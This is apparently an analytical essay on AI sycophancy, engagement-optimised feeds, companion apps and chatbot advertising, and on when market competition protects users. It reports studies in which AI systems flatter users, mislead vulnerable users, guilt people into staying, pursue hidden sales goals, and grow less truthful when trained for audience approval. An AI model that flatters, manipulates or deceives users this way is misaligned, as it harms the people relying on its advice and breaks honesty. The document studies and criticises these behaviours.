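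Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI launched despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

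By Sunday 27 April the company could see something had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the reward and as one of the results it checked in its A/B tests. Testing a model on a measure it was trained on can't reveal what that measure leaves out. The café assistant would also have passed an A/B test on approval after its ten rounds of training, although its replies had become much less useful.

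OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which suggests that it failed by the company's own standards as well as harming users. A firm that only wanted to please users would have had little reason to withdraw a version they liked. But OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own product, and the company has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up signal. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch advice that people come to regret, but it would miss a habit that keeps them satisfied for years while doing them no good.

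Users disagreed about how serious ChatGPT's sycophancy was. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of it. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, and about 10% were positive, with some people describing the chatbot as a form of therapy that was available to them. One user wrote that ChatGPT's flattery had left him deeply convinced that his project would succeed.

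### Where sycophancy comes from

OpenAI's account and the experiment by Williams and colleagues both point to users' ratings as a cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that much of the sycophancy is already present earlier in training. They studied three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. For each copy, they measured whether it abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

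After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, every model was already at least 92% as sycophantic as it was after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training had ended, when the next stage rewarded verifiable answers rather than approval.

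Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than users' preferences. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's account, because the models in the study learned from prepared pairs of replies, not from thumbs-ups in a live product. But it does mean a developer who stopped using ratings could still have a sycophantic model. The example replies may also reflect older preferences, since developers often take such replies from existing models.

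### How sycophantic assistants are in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of questions about personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

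Several of those models are now old, and one company shows signs of improvement. Anthropic sampled conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to detect sycophancy in those where people wanted personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the results, which show sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After adding training data on guidance, Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy about relationships in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's automated audit in September, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

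These are a company's measurements of its own products, and the two Anthropic measures use different definitions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. That is mildly reassuring, because strong market pressure towards flattery should have made newer models more sycophantic.

### Whether users prefer flattery

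If users prefer assistants that flatter them, companies have a reason to supply flattery. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to consult the same source again. Some of the harm falls on people who weren't using the chatbot, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

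That comparison was with a disapproving chatbot, and almost anyone might prefer approval to disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, this time including a neutral one alongside a sycophantic and a challenging one, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

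In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either used one of these chatbots regularly for three weeks or used none. Users of the sycophantic version were afterward less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this seemed to account for much of the difference. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship.

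Conlon and Schwardmann got nearly the opposite result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 areas, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked with a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their first leanings. The gap between those who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. Of 249 experts who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the gap to grow.

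They also tested a more flattering version, which was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. People found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. Their answers about reuse could determine which chatbot they got later, unlike the stated intentions in Cheng's experiments.

The findings are consistent with each other if people like flattery only up to a point. Cheng and Ibrahim compared a flattering chatbot with ones that flattered little or not at all, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with a larger one. They suggest that existing models may already be close to what users like best. Competition would then make blunt assistants more flattering, up to today's typical level, and discourage flattery far beyond it. The subject may matter too, because people probably want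 more sympathy about a quarrel with a sister than about a share portfolio.

None of these experiments measured whether customers of a real product stay longer with the version that flatters them more. For the most part, only companies can measure this.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

In the GPT-4o case, the company withdrew a product that its users had rated highly. Other products keep doing what their developers want while harming their users. The best-known example is the social media feed that ranks posts by expected engagement, such as clicks, shares and time spent watching.

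Lerman describes how such a feed can drift. The ranking determines what people see, which affects what they do, and their behaviour becomes data for the next ranking, so small early differences grow. In an experiment called MusicLab, people could listen to and download songs by unknown artists, which were ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but different songs succeeded when the experimenters repeated the process with new groups, and a song's quality did not predict its success well. This happened without any personalisation. A feed that adapts to each person can also reinforce a person's vulnerability, and Lerman cites evidence that short-video apps show users at risk of eating disorders more content about extreme dieting.

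In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. They asked Twitter users about posts that the engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users reported that these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. When the researchers re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, there was less anger, but people might have seen fewer opposing views.

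Stated preferences are also imperfect, since people may say they want more serious reading than they really do. But they have no obvious reason to pretend not to enjoy a post that the ranking picked for them.

### A user with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled this gap mathematically. In their model, users make some choices on impulse and others after reflection, and the two can conflict. The platform aims to make its users happy but can measure only how much they use it.

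A simplified version shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a woman opens a feed with ten posts she will be glad to have seen, each worth 3 units to her, followed by posts worth nothing. Each post takes a minute, and she loses 1 unit per minute because she could be doing something else. She would like to stop after the tenth post, but after that post and each later one, she carries on by impulse with probability p. On average she sees p/(1 − p) extra posts and loses 1 unit on each. She opens the app only if she expects to gain overall.

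| Change to the feed | Good posts | p | Minutes per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 10 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Better content | 15 | 0.50 | 16 | 29 |

Making the feed more tempting raises the user's time on it from 11 minutes to 29 but nearly eliminates its value to her. After one more small change, each visit would leave her 4 units worse off, so she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their fuller model, where engagement climbs steadily until users suddenly quit.

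The last row also shows more engagement than the first, but here she is much better off. Whether extra minutes are good for her depends on what produced them, and a platform that counts only minutes can't distinguish the causes. It might even choose the tempting feed, at 19 minutes, over the better one, at 16.

This platform's developers mean well but use a bad measure. If they only wanted to sell advertising by the minute, they would stop at 29 minutes on purpose and their measure would be excellent, but the woman would be just as badly off.

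In the example, she protects herself by foreseeing how long she will stay, but real people are not so good at this. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with smartphone users in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and concluded that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. They may therefore keep opening an app well after it stops being worth their time.

### Companion apps

A companion app depends on its users' attachment, as a feed depends on their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also made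 people more inclined to leave the app for good.

This meets most of the definition of exploitation. The app gains usage by triggering a reflex, and its users don't enjoy the extra time. How much this harms them is unclear, and a few more minutes of chat may do very little harm.

Evidence of larger harms is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people. But participants chose to use the app, and people who are getting lonelier may turn to chatbots for that reason. Nearly two-thirds also dropped out before the second survey, and the researchers had to rely on statistical assumptions to correct for this.

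*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions expressed 5.8 percentage points more interest in future AI companionship. The effect was largest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, so developers who want users to become attached may do best with a moderate setting. People who felt more distress at parting from the chatbot also wanted more companionship later, which could make demand self-reinforcing.

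Some users gain, like the man who was glad he stayed up. A company doesn't exploit a person with nobody to talk to merely by earning money from his conversations. It could charge the same subscription for an app that answers him when he writes and lets him go when he says goodnight.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot's developer an interest in what users buy. Shi and colleagues mention reports of adverts being tested in a search chatbot as "sponsored follow-up questions" within the conversation. A clearly marked advert needn't exploit users, because they know who is paying and can discount it, but the danger is greater when a paid recommendation looks like advice.

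Suppose the café owner asks an assistant which card reader to rent. The best one for her costs £15 a month. Another costs £25, and its maker pays the assistant's developer £40 for each customer. If the assistant recommends the second without mentioning the payment, and she follows the advice, she loses £120 a year so that the developer can earn £40. The commission-paid financial adviser did the same to his client, but an assistant can do it in millions of conversations and can know much more about each customer.

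Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as promoting one option in a financial decision, and had it talk with people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict its success. An auditor who looked only for manipulative language could therefore miss an assistant that sells effectively by choosing which facts to mention.

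Users may not notice either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair containing a dark pattern. Participants readily spotted an obvious commercial agenda but often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred some dark patterns even after recognising them, finding them comforting or convenient.

A developer could also make purchases part of the training reward. The model could then learn to mislead people without being told to. If some users bought whatever it praised, the process Williams and colleagues observed would favour praising products to those users and giving honest comparisons to the rest.

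### When engagement tracks real value

People mostly use things because they are useful. A map app with good directions gets more use than one with bad directions, and a company that ignored usage would find it hard to tell the two apart. OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann supply some of the best evidence for this reply, from an experiment in which demand for a chatbot was a fairly good guide to its value. Before some of the decisions, they asked participants whether they wanted to discuss the task with a chatbot. People tended to want one for tasks where users later found it more useful and enjoyable, but were no more likely to want one for tasks where it pushed people towards extremes. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than others did, so heavy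 users did not seem especially easy to flatter.

Social media is a less favourable case, but even there most use doesn't look like a mistake. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The rest therefore has other causes, such as wanting to see a cousin's wedding photographs.

These findings are about existing products, but a developer deciding what to change needs to know whether the extra time a change adds is worthwhile. Even if 69% of the time people spend on an app is worthwhile, the next feature could add only time that isn't, as it did for the woman whose feed became more tempting. The developer could find out by asking a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed on the app.

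## When competition protects users and when it does not

If a developer asks users the next morning whether they were glad they stayed on its product, and drops the features they regret using, it will probably lose some usage time. Whether it can sustain this loss depends on what users do next. The usual argument for markets is that the developer will gain customers, because people notice which product serves them better and switch to it.

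### What the case for competition assumes

Suppose two assistants advise café owners. One warns about the rent, and the other calls every plan brilliant. Owners who trust the second lose their savings, work out why and tell their friends. The company that makes it then loses customers until it changes the product or closes. This can happen even if nobody at either company cares about café owners, just as none of Alchian's travellers had to know which road had petrol.

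Competition protects users and other people only if three conditions hold. Users have to be able to judge a product's quality, at least after using it. They have to be able to switch to something better. They also have to bear the consequences of their choice, or they may choose a product that harms somebody else.

A restaurant meets these premises fairly well. Diners know by the end of the meal whether the food was good, they can eat elsewhere tomorrow, and they are the ones harmed if it was bad. A coding assistant comes close, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a security hole may stay hidden for years and then expose other people's data.

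Advice is harder to judge. The café owner will find out if her café fails, but she won't know what would have happened if she had followed different advice. Economists call products like the soup *experience goods*, which buyers can judge once they have used them, and products like the advice *credence goods*, which buyers often can't judge even after using them.

### Charges that buyers overlook

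An honest company that exposes its rivals' tricks can still fail to win customers. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in their 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, which studied add-ons, such as printer ink, whose price many buyers don't think about until later.

Suppose it costs a hotel £100 to put up a guest for a night. The hotel also charges £40 for parking and wifi, which cost it almost nothing to provide. Half its guests plan ahead to avoid these extras, which takes £10 worth of trouble. The other half pay. The hotel earns an average of £20 per guest from the extras, so competition pushes its room price down to £80. An honest rival has to charge £100 with everything included.

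| Guest | Total cost at the hotel with hidden extras | Total cost at the honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the extras | £120 | £100 |
| Plans ahead | £90 | £100 |

The honest hotel now advertises its rival's charges. A guest who reads the advert learns to avoid those charges by planning ahead. She then pays less at the rival than at the honest hotel, so she books with the rival.

The trick works here as long as more than a quarter of guests overlook the extras. If only a fifth overlooked them, the room price would be £92 and guests who planned ahead would pay £102 in total, so they would choose the honest hotel.

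Competition still keeps both hotels from making an excess profit, but guests who overlook the extras subsidize those who notice them. Low profits in an industry are therefore poor evidence that it treats its customers well. A free assistant that earned commission on its recommendations could work the same way, with users who follow the recommendations paying for those who check prices elsewhere.

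Careless guests are safe in this example if there are few enough of them, because the hotel offers everybody the same deal. A chatbot can behave differently with different users. Williams and colleagues trained one that learned to mislead the vulnerable 2% of its users while treating the rest well.

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if people have a weakness somebody can profit from, some business will probably find it. They compare businesses looking for profit to shoppers looking for the shortest supermarket queue, whose choices leave the queues about equally long by the time anyone else arrives. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells very large cinnamon rolls in places where travellers can smell them.

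This argument, like Alchian's, doesn't require anyone to be wicked. A manager with scruples can refuse to exploit a weakness, but that leaves the opportunity open for someone else. We can't infer from the argument how much of a market businesses that exploit weaknesses will take. But the same search for profit leads people to sell guidebooks, product tests and guarantees, which help buyers protect themselves.

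### Claims that nobody checks

Software could do some of the comparing for buyers. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each user's AI agent asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. The platforms can exaggerate but can't change their products.

Suppose three shops offer headphones that are really worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, a shop's claim is

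claim = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

where λ is how much the shop exaggerates. If λ is 0 the claim is accurate, and if λ is 1 the shop claims the maximum. When all three shops claim the maximum, the agent can only pick at random, and the user gets headphones worth 0.6 on average. A shop that became more honest on its own would make fewer sales, so none has a reason to change. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium for any number of platforms, as long as agents take claims at face value. They don't prove that a real market would end up there.

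The remedy they study is a credibility record. After each purchase, the agent learns the product's true value and adjusts a correction for the shop that sold it. If the first shop always claims 1 and delivers 0.9, the agent learns to subtract 0.1 from its claims. It learns to subtract 0.7 from the third shop's claims. The agent can then rank the shops correctly even though they are all still lying.

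Steady exaggeration therefore does little lasting harm. The trouble comes from exaggeration that varies, and from the number of purchases it takes to build the records. The user is sure to do at least as well on average as she would by staying with her original platform if the number of purchases T satisfies

T ≥ n × Ψ / (G − δ/(2ν))

and the bottom of the fraction is positive. Here n is the number of platforms, and Ψ is the cost of learning about each one. G is how much she would gain over her original platform if all claims were accurate, δ is how much the gap between a platform's claims and the truth varies, and ν is the randomness in the agent's choices. At the main settings in the paper, ν is 0.1 and Ψ is about 13.4.

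With ten platforms, a possible gain of 0.2 and steady exaggeration, the formula requires 670 purchases. If the gap varies by 0.02, it requires 1,340, and if the gap varies by 0.04, the guarantee no longer holds. These numbers are conservative, since in one of the paper's simulations users were already better off after 128 purchases, when the formula required 1,465.

Extra choice can make users worse off in the meantime. Suppose a user's original platform is worth 0.5 to her, one new platform is worth 1, and 30 others are worth nothing, but all 32 claim to offer the maximum value. Zheng and colleagues show that her first 16 purchases will be worth less than 0.1 on average, because her agent uses most of them to find out which claims are false.

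In their simulation of an invented market, credibility records left the average user 0.048 better off than staying on their original platform, though about a third of users were worse off. In a simulation built from Amazon product data, users did better with the records than by taking claims at face value, but not clearly better than if they had stayed. The Amazon simulation measured value mainly by how well a product's description matched the user's interests, which is a weak proxy for satisfaction.

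The model also assumes that users learn the exact worth of everything they buy. That is reasonable for headphones, but a café owner can't give her agent a true score for business advice. Pooling many users' records, as review sites do, would let each person learn from fewer purchases, but it would also give shops a reason to fake reviews.

### When the agent has weaknesses of its own

An agent that shops for people can have biases that sellers learn to exploit. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with six sellers, one platform and one AI shopping agent. The agent favoured products near the top of the page, as real models have done. In a test Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

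The sellers could embellish their descriptions and pay for prominence. The platform could rank products by quality, payment or a mixture of the two. Both learned by trial and error what made them money.

| Who learned | Change in quality minus price for the consumer |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Consumers gained when only the sellers learned, because sellers of better products had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, which made a polished description a sign of quality. This changed when the platform sold the top positions. In a further test, the sellers' tricks helped consumers even when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when the platform ignored quality altogether.

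The exact threshold probably depends on the simulation, in which the agent is a formula rather than a language model. Affonso also included only one platform, so consumers could not move to a rival that ranked honestly. But even with a rival available, consumers would need to notice that their agent was choosing badly, and people use such agents to avoid comparing products themselves.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

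*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment most often cited as evidence that competition corrupts AI. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts provided. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played these people based on short character descriptions, and the examples in the paper include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

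The researchers then trained the models in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trains a model on the winning versions. The second, which they call text feedback, also trains it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
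|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
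| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Eighteen of the 20 results were worse after training, but most of the changes are small. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, or from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, a difference that could easily be luck. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to be luck. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same task.

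The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama after text feedback. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain in votes from Llama with harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single run.

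The "increase in sales" is also a win rate rather than growth in sales. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie. Qwen's pitches barely improved by this measure, winning 50.5% of comparisons in the run where misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. If that rise was real, Qwen's pitches became less honest with almost no improvement in their win rate.

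Some of the labels are broader than the tests behind them. GPT-4o flagged a message as disinformation if it contained numbers that were not in the source material. One post about a bombing, for example, gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. This test would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers, and it would flag a correct figure if the source didn't include it.

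El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by traits such as age, sex and income instead of a life story. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3% of their original rates. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism therefore seem more reliable than the other results, though both audiences used the same model.

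They also tested one of the Llama models on 38 real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the gain in appeal carries over to people. The test measured only which description made them more likely to buy, so it doesn't show that they were deceived. It also didn't cover elections or social media.

The experiment involves less competition than the paper's title suggests, because it has no rival companies, prices or returning customers, and nobody receives the product. In one example, the text-feedback model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer who got a hard plastic case could return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that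 training a model to win over people who can't check its claims can make it somewhat less truthful. Work by Williams and colleagues, using different models and tasks, also supports this conclusion.

### Users who could leave but don't

The second premise can fail even if users can leave freely. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) analyses two platforms that use their users' experiences to learn what to recommend. Each platform commits to a learning algorithm, aiming to attract as many users as possible. Users then choose a platform and stay with it.

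A single user goes to whichever platform will serve her better, so in equilibrium competition gets her the best service that any available algorithm could give her. With many users, a platform's quality also depends on how much data the other users provide.

Suppose the best algorithm gives each user 5 units of value if it learns from one person and 9 if it learns from 1,000. An established app has all 1,000 users, but its mediocre algorithm gives each of them only 6. A rival then offers the best algorithm. Anyone who moved there alone would get 5, so everyone stays, although they would all get 9 if they moved together. The established app could let its service decline almost to 5 before anybody had a reason to leave.

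Competition guarantees each user only what she could have had as the sole user of the best algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that every level of service from this minimum up to the best outcome can be an equilibrium. Which one occurs depends partly on what users expect each other to do.

An obvious remedy is to make the platforms share their data, so that a newcomer can serve people as well as an established company can. But somebody has to try the unfamiliar restaurants before an app can learn which are good, and once the data is shared, each user would prefer an app that sends other people. Platforms competing for these users therefore experiment too little. As a result, for some learning problems, every equilibrium in which the two platforms behave alike is worse than the best possible outcome.

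The gap between 5 and 9 matters most for products that depend heavily on other users' data, such as video feeds. It should be smaller for a chatbot that learned chemistry from textbooks.

Habit can also keep users from switching to a better product. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated users repeatedly choose among seven AI models to answer factual questions. The users came to prefer models that had given them correct answers, and they could switch freely. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but only 36.0% when it entered halfway through. It still received the largest share after entering late, so the users did respond to quality, but that share was more than a third smaller. The exact figures mean little because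 the simulation had so few users.

Very easy switching can also harm users. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that have to try uncertain options in order to improve, which makes their service slightly worse in the short term. If every new user goes to the firm that looks even slightly better at that moment, a firm that experiments loses users and the data it would have learned from. Each firm's best strategy is then to stop running deliberate experiments, and users end up with poor service.

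When some users chose a firm at random, or one firm had a head start, better learning methods could survive and users did better. Aridor and colleagues conclude that moderate competition can produce more innovation than either very weak or very fierce competition. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the firms in this model still give people what they want, because each user cares only about the service she gets today. Later users, who have no say in the earlier choices, lose out.

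### Rivals whose biases cancel out

So far, the better outcomes have depended on somebody offering a good product. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can sometimes do well even if every company wants to mislead them, as long as the companies want to mislead them in different directions.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug makers. Each maker wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug. There are two drugs, A and B, and half of patients need each. The right drug is worth 1 to the patient and the wrong one is worth 0. Each maker's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 4 if the doctor prescribes its drug.

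| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Benefit to patient | Maker A's payoff | Maker B's payoff | Average of the makers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Both makers care far more about sales than about patients. But their payoffs always average to the patient's benefit plus 2, so their biases cancel out. Because adding a constant makes no difference, the doctor's goal lies in the *convex hull* of the makers' goals, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

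Now suppose both models give useless advice, and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. Maker A gets 4.5 on average and maker B gets 0.5. If maker B changed its model to recommend the drug each patient needed, the doctor would prescribe each drug half the time, always correctly, and both makers would get 3. Maker B would gain 2.5 by giving honest advice, so the useless advice can't last.

The general proof follows the same steps. If the truth would help the doctor, it would also raise the average of the makers' payoffs, so at least one maker must gain by telling it. An outcome is therefore stable only if the doctor does as well as she would with a perfectly honest model. If some weighted average of the makers' goals is within ε of the doctor's goal rather than equal to it, she loses at most 2ε.

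The condition fails if nobody profits from the best option. Suppose some patients need physiotherapy, which neither maker sells. When the doctor prescribes it, each maker gets 1. If neither maker mentions it and they split those patients between their drugs, each gets 2 on average. Both makers are therefore biased against physiotherapy, so no weighted average of their goals matches the doctor's.

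Flattery is a bias of this kind. If every company gains when users feel pleased and come back, then every weighted average of the companies' goals also favours pleasing users. A tenth flattering assistant would not help the café owner. She needs a company that gains from telling her about the rent, such as one that charges her a share of her future profits.

The theorem also assumes the first two premises, that the doctor knows in advance how each model behaves and that she can ignore any of them without penalty. In another version, she tests all the models and then uses only the best one, which is closer to how people choose a subscription. She must still be able to measure how much each model helps her.

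Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of language models match people's views by comparing the models' answers with people's answers to public opinion surveys, among other data. The best mixture matched people substantially better than the best single model. The best mixture can't do worse, because a mixture can give all its weight to one model, so the size of the improvement is what matters. However, the surveys covered the models' opinions, not the commercial goals of the companies that make them.

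A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the argument to many users with different goals. If companies can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition protects every user. But if each company has to give everyone the same model, the market can settle on advice that is useless to all of them. For example, a company might be glad to tell house buyers which homes are overpriced but not want sellers to know. If it can't tell buyers without also telling sellers, it may tell neither.

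Personalisation protects users in this model because each user understands what every provider's model would do for her and picks the best. But the vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues rated harmful advice highest, so personalisation made them easier to exploit.

### Costs that fall on other people

Even when users can judge products perfectly and switch freely, competition protects only those users. Suppose a hotel owner wants an assistant to write fake reviews of his hotel. He can easily see which assistant writes the most convincing ones and switch to it in a minute. Competition for customers like him will make the fake reviews more convincing, which harms the people who read them.

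The doctor's case can have the same flaw. Suppose the strongest antibiotic is slightly better for each patient but makes bacteria more resistant over time. If the doctor cares only about the patient in front of her, the theorem guarantees that the drug makers' models will help her choose the strongest antibiotic every time. The resistance harms future patients, whose interests are not part of her goal.

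Political messages and news posts are especially likely to harm people other than the user. A voter who believes a false statistic has only one vote, so his mistake has little effect on him, and he has little reason to spend an evening checking the figure. Because voters have so little reason to check, more of them vote on false information, and everyone has to live under the government they elect.

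### Which products competition is likely to improve

The table applies the premises to five uses of AI. The entries are judgements, since no experiment has compared these cases directly.

| Use | Can users judge the result? | Can they leave? | Who else pays for mistakes? | Likely effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program for oneself | Yes, by running it | Easily | Almost nobody | Better service |
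| Buying headphones through an agent | Yes, after delivery | Easily | Almost nobody | Better service for frequent buyers |
| Advice on a business plan | Often not, even years later | Easily | Family and lenders | Uncertain, with a pull towards flattery |
| A personalised video feed | Partly | At the cost of a feed that knows them less well | People harmed by false posts | Uncertain |
| Writing fake reviews | Yes | Easily | Everyone who reads them | More harm |

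In the first two cases, users can learn from their mistakes, and a company that serves them badly loses their money. The business plan case is different because owners can quickly judge how pleasant the advice is, but not how good it is. Easier switching then strengthens the incentive to give pleasant advice. In the last case, competition is harmful because the premises about judging and switching hold perfectly.

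## Liability, regulation and agreements that change what competition rewards

A hotel owner who pays for an AI assistant to write fake reviews gets the reviews he wanted, so neither he nor the company that makes the assistant has a financial reason to stop. Courts, regulators and agreements among companies can give them one by making fake reviews less profitable.

### Giving up a profitable practice alone

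Suppose two companies run companion apps, and both use guilt to keep users from ending conversations. The tactic mostly gains time that users would have spent on the rival app, and it harms the reputation of all companion apps, so both companies would earn more if neither used it. The table shows invented yearly profits in millions of pounds, with company A's first.

| | B keeps the tactic | B drops it |
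|---|---|---|
| A keeps the tactic | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| A drops it | 2, 9 | 6, 6 |

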